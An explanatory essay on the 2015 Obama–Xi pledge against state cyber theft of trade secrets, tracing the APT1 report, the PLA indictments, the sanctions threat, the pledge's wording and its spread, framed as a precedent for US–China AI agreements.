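# The 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement as a precedent for US–China agreements on AI

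## What dispute led to the 2015 agreement?

The 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement is a set of commitments that US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. In the central commitment, the 2015 pledge, each government promised not to hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal business secrets for the benefit of companies. Break-ins at companies by Chinese groups fell around that time, but the decline began more than a year before the pledge, and by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken it. People discussing AI agreements look back at the pledge because any major AI accord would need the consent of the same two governments, and because it restrained an activity that leaves outsiders very little to inspect.

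The United States and China disagreed over whether commercial cyber espionage should be treated differently from national-security espionage. Washington accepted that states spy to inform their own leaders or armed forces, and it never asked Beijing to stop doing so. It objected to the commercial kind, in which hackers steal a company's secrets and pass them to its competitors. According to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, no Chinese leader had recognised this distinction before Xi did so in 2015. Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016), in *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, describe nine rounds of unofficial talks from 2009 onward in which Chinese experts understood the complaint but would not discuss whether commercial espionage was legitimate.

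### How an intrusion works

A detailed public account of the method comes from Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which follows a single Chinese hacking group through the networks of 141 organisations, 115 of them in the United States. Mandiant is an American company that investigates break-ins on behalf of the victims. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the trade's term for a well-resourced group that keeps coming back.)

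The group usually got in by spear phishing, which means sending an email written for a particular recipient that appears to come from a colleague or acquaintance. In April 2012 Mandiant's own staff received one about a press release. It appeared to come from their chief executive, Kevin Mandia, but was sent from a free webmail account that someone had opened in his name. When another target wrote back that the message they had received might not be genuine, a reply saying "It's legit" arrived within 20 minutes.

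Opening the attachment or link installs a backdoor, software that lets an outsider send commands to the machine. The backdoor starts the connection to the intruders' server because firewalls are better at blocking traffic that starts outside a network than traffic that starts inside it. One family of backdoors fetched a web page and read commands from text hidden in the page's code. Threat-intelligence firms call this successful remote entry a network compromise. The intruders then gain wider access rights, map the network and move from machine to machine, before compressing the files they want and sending them out.

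The group later returned to the networks it had broken into. In the 91 cases where Mandiant could date both the start and the end of the intrusion, the group kept its access for 356 days on average, and in one case for almost five years. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single organisation in ten months. The stolen material included manufacturing processes and test results. It also included price lists, negotiating positions and executives' email, which are very useful to anyone negotiating with the victim.

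Victims were slow to notice breaches. FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, reported that the median breach in 2014 went undiscovered for 205 days, counting attackers of every origin (Weedon, 2015, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Only 31 percent of the organisations had found the breach themselves.

### Who was doing it, and how anyone knew

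Attribution means establishing, from technical and other evidence, who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Outside government, threat-intelligence firms do most of it. They sort the intrusions they find on customers' networks into groups by shared tools, servers and habits. In 2015 FireEye had 3,100 customers in 67 countries and was watching more than 20 groups in China. These firms' evidence is limited because they see best where they have customers. Mandiant warned that the growing number of victims it found each year might reflect the company's own growth.

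Mandiant traced APT1 to Shanghai but had only circumstantial evidence linking it to a particular institution there. Over two years, Mandiant watched the group log in to its own attack servers 1,905 times. In 97 percent of those sessions the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, and nearly all the internet addresses were traced to China, most of them to Shanghai. One operator had used a Shanghai telephone number to register email accounts. Two of the four Shanghai networks involved serve the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, occupies a 12-storey building. The unit requires its staff to know English and to train in computer network operations, and 87 percent of the victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. China Telecom had supplied the unit with special fibre-optic lines in the name of national defence.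 The only other explanation Mandiant could offer, drily, was that a secret organisation with the same skills and mission was working just outside the unit's gates.

Unit 61398 is the cover name of a bureau in what was then the signals-intelligence department of the PLA's General Staff. Because the PLA answers to the Communist Party, Mandiant reasoned that senior party members must have directed any hacking campaign on this scale, but it did not produce an order from them. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, also sponsored hacking groups. Harold and colleagues report that most of the groups researchers identified in the following years belonged to either the PLA or the MSS. Weedon adds that at least three groups worked for hire and that some hackers took private jobs on the side. Because the hackers had different employers, it was later hard to say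 what a change in the total number of intrusions meant.

The evidence was weakest on whether the stolen files reached the companies that were supposed to profit. Mandiant acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of who received them. It described one suggestive case, in which the group had access to the email of a wholesale supplier's executives for two and a half years from 2008, during which China negotiated a double-digit cut in the supplier's price. Mandiant said this might be coincidence. It also noted that the victims' industries included at least four of the seven that China's five-year plan singled out for growth. Weedon found the same pattern across hacking groups, with 22 targeting makers of high-end equipment and 19 targeting next-generation information technology. The targets do match the plan, but its categories are broad enough to include many large technology companies,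 and an army would want much of the same material.

### The accusation becomes official

For years American officials had complained to Beijing in private and avoided naming China in public. The main exception came in January 2010, when Google disclosed an intrusion and Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, demanded an explanation. The APT1 report, published in February 2013, made it much easier to accuse China openly. Harold and colleagues call it the first public argument that traced commercial espionage to the Chinese government and not merely to hackers in China. The report undercut Chinese officials' standard reply that they could not police 600 million internet users, since they could presumably police their own soldiers.

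Mandiant had used only unclassified material, so politicians could endorse its findings without exposing secret sources, and the heads of both congressional intelligence committees promptly did. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) credits Mandiant's report with giving Washington momentum to confront Beijing. FireEye was judging its own subsidiary's work, but Harold and colleagues also treat the report as the justification for singling out China. In March 2013 Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, asked Beijing in a New York speech to recognise the "urgency and scope of this problem", VOA reported.

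The Pentagon followed on 6 May with its yearly report on the Chinese military, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress*. It described intrusions into computers around the world, some of which appeared "attributable directly to the Chinese government and military". This was a sharp change from earlier editions. Segal notes in *Three Thoughts on Cyber and the Defense Department's Report* that the 2010 edition called it "unclear" whether the PLA was involved, and the 2012 edition referred only to "Chinese actors". However, the Pentagon mostly alleged espionage of the permitted kind, against the diplomatic, economic and defence-industry sectors that support American defence programmes. It added that the information could benefit China's high-technology industries. The public argument of 2013 often failed to distinguish the two kinds of spying, even though the American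 position depended on that distinction.

Obama raised the complaint with Xi on 7 and 8 June 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in the California desert. His public comments were mild. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi Jinping*, he described hacking and theft as international concerns, often the work of non-state actors, and predicted that China would come to share American worries as its economy relied more on research. Xi answered that China was also a victim of cyber attacks and that press coverage gave the false impression that the threat came mainly from China.

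Obama went further in private. Donilon told reporters that Obama had raised the thefts in the economic session on the second morning and had called a solution "really key" to economic relations, according to American Forces Press Service's *Obama, Xi Agree North Korea Must Denuclearize* (2013). The choice of session was deliberate, because it presented the thefts as a trade grievance, separate from ordinary spying. Yang Jiechi, Xi's senior foreign-policy adviser, denied that China was responsible for recent attacks on American networks and hoped that cybersecurity would become "a new bright spot in our cooperation", The Washington Times (2013) reported. The talks produced a mandate for a new working group of officials to discuss rules of behaviour. The group achieved little, and China suspended it in May 2014, when the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking.

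### Snowden and the charge of hypocrisy

Just before the summit, newspapers began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. The first documents described surveillance programmes inside the United States and, as VOA News' *US Pressure on China Over Hacking to Remain* (2013) noted, had little to do with China. But the first reporter to question Obama at Sunnylands asked whether the revelations weakened the American position. Obama replied that surveillance was different from theft.

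That answer became less convincing later that month, when Snowden, by then in Hong Kong, alleged that the NSA had been hacking computers there and in mainland China since 2009, and had broken into the large routers that carry other people's traffic. The China Story's *Hacking* quotes the claim. The Diplomat's *The US and China Trade Barbs On Cyber* (2013) reports that the alleged targets included Chinese mobile-phone companies and universities.

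The Snowden disclosures did not show the NSA handing Chinese trade secrets to American firms, so the distinction between commercial theft and other spying still held logically. But Washington had drawn that distinction itself, and it permitted the kind of spying the United States excelled at while forbidding the kind it said it did not need. After Snowden, people in Beijing or Berlin could see this as somewhat self-serving. In Reuters' *Snowden affair clouds US attempts to press China to curb cyber theft*, James McGregor, a business consultant in China, summed up the Chinese reply as "You do it. We do it. What's the big deal?"

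Chinese officials had until then relied on denial. In January 2013 the defence ministry said it was "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the military without conclusive evidence, and the foreign ministry responded to the APT1 report in much the same way. Now they could accuse the United States in turn. The state news agency Xinhua called it "the biggest villain in our age". *A case of the thief crying, 'Stop! Thief!'* (Wang, 2013), published in the state-run China Daily, urged Americans to stop peeping into other people's backyards.

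FireEye judged that the momentum of early 2013 quickly dissipated after Snowden's disclosures, and Harold and colleagues think the disclosures made it harder to rally other countries behind the distinction. Analysts whom VOA News consulted at the time expected China's advantage to be temporary. Both views hold up reasonably well. The disclosures made Washington less persuasive, and the 2013 talks made no progress. But Washington could still coerce China, and it turned next to indictments and the threat of sanctions.

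In private, few Chinese experts and officials denied that China spied for economic ends when Harold and colleagues interviewed them in May 2015. One said that cybersecurity might be among Washington's top five concerns with China but only in the top ten or twenty for the Chinese side. The interviewees were more worried that the United States could catch China cheating on an agreement about hacking, while China could not catch the United States.

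### What did the thefts cost?

Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, called the online theft of intellectual property "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Many commentaries repeat the phrase, including Brookings' *Big issues facing the Internet*. Alexander put the American loss to China at $300 billion a year, a figure that Harold and colleagues report without giving a calculation.

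A second well-known estimate came from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a bipartisan panel of former senior officials. In May 2013 it estimated losses to theft by all countries at about $320 billion a year, equal to annual American exports to Asia, and attributed between 50 and 80 percent of the theft to China. If those percentages apply to the value of the losses, China's share was between $160 billion and $256 billion, which is below Alexander's figure even before excluding theft that didn't involve hacking. Richard Ellings, who co-wrote the commission's report, told Reuters that theft more commonly involved planted or bribed employees, often with some hacking alongside. Quoting the full $320 billion as the cost of Chinese hacking therefore overstates what the commission found.

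In July 2013, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, produced an estimate roughly a tenth the size of Alexander's. It set rough bounds by analogy with losses that others had already measured, such as those from car crashes and pilferage. Harold and colleagues suspect that the net harm may be even lower, and treat the true value as unknown.

A tenfold gap is unsurprising given how little anyone can observe. APT1 deleted its compressed archives after sending them out, and few victims kept records showing what had left their networks. Some cared more about restoring their systems than about finding out what they had lost. Even a complete list of what was taken would not establish the size of the loss, because a company still has its designs after someone copies them. Its loss depends on whether a competitor receives the designs, understands them and wins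 business as a result, and Mandiant had no direct evidence of this.

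## What did the two presidents promise on 25 September 2015?

Obama and Xi announced their cyber agreement at a news conference in the White House Rose Garden, and each government then issued its own list of what the state visit had achieved. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) has four bullet points on cybersecurity. The same four points make up item 48 of 49 in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

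### The four commitments

Under the first point, each government should respond promptly when the other asks for information or assistance about malicious cyber activity. The two also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity coming from their own territory, and to update each other on the investigations. These duties are soft, because cooperation has to be consistent with each country's own laws and the updates are due only "as appropriate".

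Obama and Xi discussed hackers who do not work for any government. In the official White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama says Xi told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this because he could not answer for every American either. He wanted Xi to show that the Chinese state was not sponsoring the hacking and that it would help enforce the law against private hackers.

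In the third point of the 2015 pledge, the two governments promised to work on international norms of state behaviour in cyberspace, welcomed a recent report by a group of United Nations experts, and agreed to set up a senior experts group of their own.

The last point created the Joint Dialogue, a ministerial meeting on cybercrime to be held twice a year, starting before the end of 2015. Officials could use a hotline to escalate problems with answering requests. The American attorney general and secretary of homeland security would co-chair, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies would take part. China would send an official of ministerial rank and representatives of four agencies, including the police ministry and the MSS, which sponsored hacking groups.

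The PLA was not on the list. In *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*, Mattis (2015) thought this cast doubt on the whole arrangement, because neither the police nor the MSS has authority to enter a PLA compound and investigate.

The governments gave the Joint Dialogue the narrow job of reviewing how quickly and how well each side answered requests. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement*, Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson described it more ambitiously, as a way to ensure that "these commitments are upheld", including the ban on theft. But neither government's list includes a procedure for deciding whether someone has broken that ban.

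### The central sentence

In the one-sentence 2015 pledge, the governments agreed that neither of them "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The ban applies only when a government acts "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

"Conduct" is the clearest term. It covers hacking by a government's own personnel, such as members of the PLA's Unit 61398, but not by criminals working for themselves. The governments did not define what counts as part of the government, which matters in a country with many state-owned companies. If a state-owned steelmaker hired its own hackers, lawyers could argue either way about whether the government had conducted the theft.

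"Knowingly support" extends the ban to helpers outside the government. It plainly covers a ministry that pays a contractor to steal designs for a manufacturer. In *China Did Accept the American Formulation in the Cyber Deal*, Goldsmith (2015), a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, could not tell whether it also covers officials who know about a group's thefts and simply tolerate them. The word "knowingly" also lets leaders claim in their defence that they were unaware of what a local office or a moonlighting officer was doing.

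"Theft of intellectual property" covers many kinds of information, including blueprints and the business files and email that APT1 collected. But it does not cover hacking without theft, so a government could break into a company's network and take nothing, or wipe the company's computers, without violating the pledge. It also does not cover the theft of federal personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which had angered Americans that year.

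The pledge covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, which excludes theft by bribed or planted employees. A second White House *FACT SHEET* (2015), on economic relations, partly fills this gap. In it, the two governments affirmed that states should not carry out or knowingly support misappropriation of the same kinds of secrets by any method. This statement is broader than the cyber pledge but weaker, because "states should not" expresses a principle rather than a promise about one's own conduct, as "neither country's government will" does.

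Most of the difficulty is in the intent clause. Hackers who steal the design of a turbine break the pledge if they mean to help a turbine manufacturer, but not if they mean to help the navy. Goldsmith pointed out that a government could also take commercial secrets to promote its national or economic security or to enforce its laws, and that the United States apparently does so. He expected China and the United States to disagree about the clause because they have very different ideas of what economic security includes.

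### Loopholes that suited both governments

Six months later, Goldsmith was blunter, calling the agreement "full of loopholes" in *China and Cybertheft* (2016). He had an example from that week, when Michael Rogers, the director of the NSA, told a House subcommittee that hackers in China were still targeting private companies' networks. As Goldsmith noted, this did not establish a breach. The public could not tell from Rogers's words whether the Chinese government was behind the intrusions, or whether it meant to help Chinese firms. In The Parallax's *U.S.-China cyberdeal*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Vagle called the arrangement essentially a gentleman's agreement, with gaps that the United States could exploit as easily as China.

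James Lewis, a cybersecurity specialist in Washington, argued for the deal on a podcast quoted in *James Lewis on the China Cyber Deal* (Wittes, 2015). He conceded that all four elements had problems, which he said the American negotiators knew and the Chinese probably did too, and that the two sides would have to resolve them while carrying out the agreement. But he was impressed that China had made the commitment at all, calling it "a sea change in Chinese policy". He suspected that China would come to regret it, because the United States would track compliance closely.

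Goldsmith and Lewis disagreed less than this suggests. Goldsmith accepted that China had adopted the exact line the United States had been pressing other countries to accept. He doubted that the negotiators had settled the ambiguities in private, because getting Beijing to accept even the general formula "was likely hard enough".

The wording also let both presidents make the promise without admitting anything. At the news conference, Obama said that the American government does not engage in economic cyber espionage for commercial gain, and Xi said that China opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets. Each was promising not to do something he said his government did not do. Mattis objected that such a promise meant nothing if China really did not steal, and hoped that Chinese officials had been franker in private. The objection is fair, but Beijing had denied the thefts for years,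 and a text that required a confession would probably have got no further than the 2013 talks.

Better drafting could have settled whether tolerating a hacking group counts as supporting it. The ambiguity about intent would have been harder to remove, because Washington wanted the intent clause. Without it, the United States would have had to give up stealing foreign companies' secrets for its own security purposes.

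### The Chinese text

Xi's spoken version left out the intent clause. In the interpreter's English, he said that neither government would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, this is a broader promise than the written text, since it would also forbid stealing weapons designs for the armed forces. But it omits the distinction between commercial and other espionage, and Goldsmith at first suspected that China had avoided accepting that distinction. He corrected himself two days later, after Adam Segal pointed him to the Chinese outcome list, where the English version of the sentence matches the White House's word for word.

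Other Chinese statements were similarly loose. Xi had said in Seattle three days before the announcement that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form" (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*). *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft* (Wu and Zhang, 2015), in the state-run China Daily, reported that the two sides had agreed "not to conduct or support cybertheft". Wang (2016), at Fudan University in Shanghai, described in *中美经济网络间谍争端的冲突根源与调适路径* a consensus that neither country would engage in or support "economic" cyber espionage, a term that could cover more than theft to benefit companies.

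The list in Chinese is much closer to the American wording. China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) prints the Chinese and English together. The Chinese sentence uses 不得 ("must not") and renders "knowingly" as 在知情情况下, roughly "while aware of the situation". It expresses purpose by forbidding theft carried out "so as to" put "its" companies or commercial sectors at an advantage, though it has no separate word for "intent". The word "its" makes the Chinese slightly narrower than the English, which would also forbid stealing on behalf of a third country's companies.

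In the parallel sentence on economic relations, the China Daily text translates "knowingly" as 有意, which means "intentionally". The difference could matter if an agency knew that a contractor was stealing for a company and kept paying the contractor for other work. The agency would be supporting the theft knowingly, but perhaps not intentionally. The 2015 pledge itself, however, uses the stricter translation. None of these differences gives China an obvious way to evade the pledge, and Mattis found the language straightforward in both versions.

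### A promise without legal force

The 2015 pledge is a political commitment, meaning that the governments declared what they would do without taking on a duty under international law. It did not go to the US Senate for approval, as a treaty would. It has no penalties, inspections, expiry date or withdrawal procedure. Obama called it a "common understanding", and Mattis preferred "affirmation" because he thought "agreement" was too formal.

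The governments used more formal documents for other issues during the visit. They signed a memorandum of understanding on development aid and completed new annexes to two existing memoranda on avoiding military accidents. On cybersecurity, they published only the points in their lists. In mid-October, Conventus Law (2015) reported that no more detailed documents had come out.

Enforcement therefore depended on what each government was willing to do on its own. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" Obama said at the news conference, adding that his administration would be watching carefully. An executive order on sanctions from April 2015 already let the US government freeze the assets of people and firms involved in serious hacking. Obama told Xi that he would use the order, and any other tools he had, against both past and future hacking. The American law firm Akin Gump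 told its clients in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that Washington could still act against Chinese companies that had already profited from stolen information.

The same lawyers thought that the promise mattered despite its form, because it effectively committed Xi himself and so gave China more to lose by breaking it. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, answered "No" when a congressional committee asked whether he was optimistic that the deal would stop Chinese hacking.

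### Did they also promise to spare critical infrastructure?

The two presidents did not promise to refrain from attacking each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in peacetime, although some accounts of the agreement say they did. Neither the four American points nor item 48 of the Chinese list contains such a promise.

The mistake probably began with press coverage. Days before Xi's visit, David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the two governments were negotiating a commitment not to be the first to use cyber attacks against the other's critical infrastructure. Several commentaries discussed this prospective deal, including *The Limits of a US-China Cyber Deal* (Tiezzi, 2015). The presidents announced commitments on a different subject.

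The two presidents came closest to a promise on critical infrastructure when they welcomed the UN experts' report of July 2015, which includes a voluntary norm against deliberately damaging it. But the two governments didn't single out any norm from the report, and described it only as one that "addresses norms of behavior and other crucial issues". Welcoming a report is much weaker than promising to follow each of its recommendations. China and the United States went a little further in November, when they joined the other G20 leaders in endorsing the view that all states should abide by norms of responsible behaviour, but the leaders didn't mention infrastructure there either.

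### How the wording spread

Britain got its own version within a month, during Xi's state visit to London. It is one sentence in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK-China Joint Statement 2015* (2015), between a new security dialogue and a line on human rights. It was no more binding than the original, and The Register's *UK/China cyber security deal* (2015) reported that government spokespeople would not describe it as legally binding.

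The G20 (2015) leaders went further at Antalya in Turkey, where they put the rule into paragraph 26 of their communiqué and applied it to every country. Obama, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*, said afterwards that the United States had drafted the norms. Another White House *FACT SHEET* (2015), on the summit, presents the norms as building on his agreement with Xi. Germany and China were aiming for a similar deal by 2016, according to the South China Morning Post's *Handshake to end the hacking*.

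Australia and Canada also reached agreements with China in 2017, both through new or recent security dialogues (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *High-Level Security Dialogue with China*, 2017; Prime Minister of Canada, 2017).

| Parties | Date | What they ruled out | Purpose that triggers the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 25 September 2015 | "conduct or knowingly support" | advantages "to companies or commercial sectors" |
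| Britain and China | 22 October 2015 | "conduct or support" | "providing competitive advantage" |
| G20 | 15–16 November 2015 | "conduct or support" | advantages "to companies or commercial sectors" |
| Australia and China | 21 April 2017 | "conduct or support" | "obtaining competitive advantage" |
| Canada and China | 22 June 2017 | "conduct or knowingly support" | advantages "to companies or commercial sectors" |

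The British, Australian and G20 versions omit "knowingly", so on paper a government can no longer plead ignorance. The British and Australian versions also omit the mention of companies, so they do not specify whose competitive advantage counts. A government could read them as covering advantages for the state itself, although the drafters may only have been shortening a long sentence. The G20 version uses "should", the weaker verb found in the economic fact sheet. Canada's version is almost identical to the American original.

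China had become more willing to discuss the subject. Public Policy Forum's *Consultative on China* (2018), a record of discussions at a Canadian think tank, reports that a few years earlier Beijing would not talk about industrial espionage at all. It dates the change to the G20 statement, but Britain's agreement came more than three weeks before that. It also reports, second-hand and without figures, that the volume of espionage had fallen in countries with earlier agreements. However, a later briefing note for G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, calls the threat "more significant than ever" despite the 2015 norm.

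## Why did Beijing agree?

In May 2015, four months before the pledge, Chinese officials and experts told Harold and colleagues that China could not formally negotiate on cybersecurity while five of its army officers were under American indictment. The US government then threatened Chinese companies with sanctions, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, and by late September Xi had accepted the American formula. Two former American officials who took part in the talks told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that Beijing gave in because it feared the sanctions and the damage they would do to the visit. That probably explains why China made the promise when it did, but it is much less clear that the same pressure could have secured a promise that required China to give up more.

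### The indictment of May 2014

On 19 May 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that a grand jury in western Pennsylvania had indicted five officers of Unit 61398, the PLA unit in Mandiant's report. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. The 31 counts covered conduct from 2006 to 2014 and included computer fraud, identity theft, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors accused three officers of breaking into networks or trying to, and the other two of supporting them, for instance by managing the internet domains they used.

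The victims were five companies and a trade union.

| Victim | Its dealings with China at the time | What prosecutors said the hackers took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear power) | Building four power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company | Designs for pipes and pipe supports; senior managers' emails |
| SolarWorld (solar panels) | Trade litigation over cheap Chinese imports | Thousands of files on cash flow, production and costs; correspondence with its lawyers |
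| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers |
| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | A joint venture and a trade dispute with the same state-owned company | Network credentials for almost every employee |
| United Steelworkers (trade union) | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |
| Alcoa (aluminium) | A new partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the partnership |

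Harold and colleagues noticed that every victim was either a business partner or a legal opponent of Chinese companies, and that the hackers took very little intellectual property. They suspect that even the Westinghouse pipe designs may have been useful mainly for estimating the company's costs before bargaining over price. On this evidence, the thefts helped Chinese negotiators and lawyers more than Chinese engineers.

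The prosecutors also gave some indication of who received the stolen files, which Mandiant could not do. They alleged that Unit 61398 assigned one of the officers, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming work for a state-owned company between 2006 and at least 2009. They said this work included a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, with information about American companies. No court has tested these allegations, because the defendants never came to the United States.

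David Hickton, the federal prosecutor in Pittsburgh who brought the case, spent more than 1,000 hours talking to victims to get their cooperation, according to CyberWire's *A ten-year retrospective on the monumental cyberespionage indictment*. He had to persuade them that helping him would not make them targets again.

China summoned the American ambassador and said that the charges rested on "fabricated facts" (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). It also suspended the working group, so the indictment's first diplomatic effect was to halt the official talks on hacking.

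### Su Bin

On 28 June 2014 Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aerospace professional living in Canada. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why China hacks the world*, hackers had stolen some 630,000 files on the C-17, a Boeing military transport aircraft, and the FBI believed Su was their buyer. He later admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that he had told the hackers which people, companies and technologies to target. They sent him lists of the files they could reach, he chose which ones they should steal, and he translated some of the stolen material into Chinese.

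Unlike the five officers, Su was in custody, and his case showed that people involved in hacking could face an American court if they lived or travelled outside China. He waived extradition only in February 2016, five months after the pledge, so his guilty plea cannot have prompted it. His arrest came early enough to have worried Beijing, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. The case concerned a military aircraft, whose secrets any air force would want, while the American complaint was about theft for companies.

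### Sanctions, and a theft of another kind

Obama signed the sanctions order on 1 April 2015. It authorised the Treasury secretary, in consultation with the attorney general and the secretary of state, to freeze foreigners' assets and bar commercial transactions with them. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure, disruption of major networks and theft of trade secrets. The most important provision here let the Treasury punish a company that benefited from stolen secrets, even if it had no part in the hacking.

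Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury adviser, explained how sanctions work in The Washington Post's *U.S. developing sanctions against China over cyberthefts* (2015). Most significant financial institutions refuse to deal with anyone on the American sanctions list, whatever their own country's law requires. A large multinational on the list would lose much of its access to international finance, and Goldman thought it would "effectively be put out of business". Sanctions also let officials keep more of their evidence secret than a criminal trial would.

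The government did not use the order that spring. In June, American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's staff records, and had taken data on more than 22 million current and former employees and family members. The administration judged this to be traditional intelligence work and did not plan to sanction anyone for it. However, the Post reported that officials who had been wavering about firm action on commercial theft came to support it because the breach was so severe. Harold and colleagues suggest that the breach also made the United States look readier to risk escalation.

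The Post reported on 30 August that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals who had benefited from stolen secrets, and might decide within two weeks whether to impose them. Xi was due to visit in September. One official thought the White House might wait a few days out of courtesy to a visiting head of state, but did not expect it to change its mind. Jeffrey Bader, Obama's former chief adviser on Asia, thought China would probably retaliate.

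The next morning, Goldsmith (2015) objected to the administration deliberating in public, in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*. In *Xi’s First State Visit to US*, Glaser and Vitello (2016) read the leak as deliberate and timed to force the issue before Xi arrived. Their reading fits events better, since a Chinese envoy was in Washington ten days after the leak.

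Beijing had also heard the threat in private. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, visited in late August and, by Glaser and Vitello's account, apparently warned that the summit would suffer if China did nothing about the thefts. A news report reposted as Cybersecurity Caucus' *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015) gives more detail, all from unnamed American and Chinese sources. In this version, Rice showed Chinese officials a list of about two dozen companies that a cyber unit of the US military had spent months compiling, and described the sanctions under consideration. She then repeated this at the American ambassador's residence to Chinese policy researchers and senior executives, whose companies had money at stake.

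The report puts the number of threatened companies at 25 or more. But *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015), in the Wall Street Journal, said that officials expected to target about five. Both figures may be accurate. Rice's list may have contained every suspect, while the officials were counting only the companies they were ready to act against. If so, Beijing heard a threat several times larger than the one Washington was preparing to carry out.

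### Four days in September

Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of China's domestic security agencies, to Washington as his special envoy from 9 to 12 September. According to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), Meng met Rice and James Comey, the FBI director. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, brought members of the Chinese delegation together with officials from several departments, including the Treasury, which would have imposed any sanctions.

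According to a Los Angeles Times reconstruction, Meng brought a message that China was willing to stop using state resources to steal American business secrets. But on the evening of 11 September, his last in Washington, the two sides had still not settled the details. At nine o'clock a group of junior Chinese officials hurried to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House, and could not get past the Secret Service gatehouse. The negotiators moved to the Marriott Wardman Park hotel, where about two dozen officials and interpreters exchanged drafts until three in the morning.

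The talks nearly failed because the Americans wanted Xi to say publicly that China would not help companies steal, which could sound like a confession. Beijing eventually agreed, and its language changed within days. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesman said China opposed cyber espionage launched from its territory and would hold anyone responsible to account. Around the same time, the Chinese authorities arrested a handful of hackers whom they connected to the OPM breach. On 22 September Xi told the Wall Street Journal that his government did not steal commercial secrets or encourage Chinese companies to do so, and he made his promise in Seattle that evening.

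Meanwhile, the Americans kept up the public pressure. Obama told chief executives on 15 September that the government was preparing measures to show China that it was more than "mildly upset". Six days later, Rice said in a speech that the thefts had to stop. But the administration had already put the sanctions on hold. *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) cites a Reuters source who said that officials wanted to avoid overshadowing the visit. Another official told the Post that the hotel talks had produced enough of a framework for the visit to go ahead undisturbed, which was "clearly" what the Chinese wanted.

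The Los Angeles Times goes further, reporting that the American side privately said it would not pursue sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with Obama's warning on 25 September that he might still punish past hacking. The terms of the assurance are not public, but it may have covered only the sanctions package prepared that summer, or may have depended on China's later behaviour.

### Did the indictment do it?

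John Carlin, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave his own department much of the credit. In a speech at Harvard in December 2015, he described China's shift from indignant denials of the indictment to Xi's commitment. Goldsmith asked him how charges that would never reach a courtroom could have done this. Carlin answered that spies dislike exposure, and that the indictment had proved the United States could identify individual hackers and was willing to publish what it knew. He added that it might have alerted Chinese leaders who had not known about the thefts. Together with the sanctions order, the indictment showed that the United States would keep increasing the penalties until China stopped.

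The claim that China's leaders were unaware of the hacking is only partly convincing. Obama had complained to Xi at Sunnylands in June 2013, so Xi knew about the general accusation well before the indictment. He may not have known what particular officers were doing, or for whom. The indictment also burdened the five officers personally, since they could no longer safely visit the United States or any country that might extradite them. That could matter to a hacker who wanted to educate his children abroad, but it hardly affected the Chinese state.

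Carlin's best evidence is a reported change in the PLA's behavior. Wittes (2015), in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*, quotes a Washington Post report in which current and former American officials said that the PLA had cut back its commercial hacking after the indictments. They said that PLA leaders, with Xi's approval, had reviewed its hacking and cracked down on officers who sold stolen information on the side. Wittes had doubted the value of the indictments and changed his mind, though he still did not see why they bothered Chinese officials so much.

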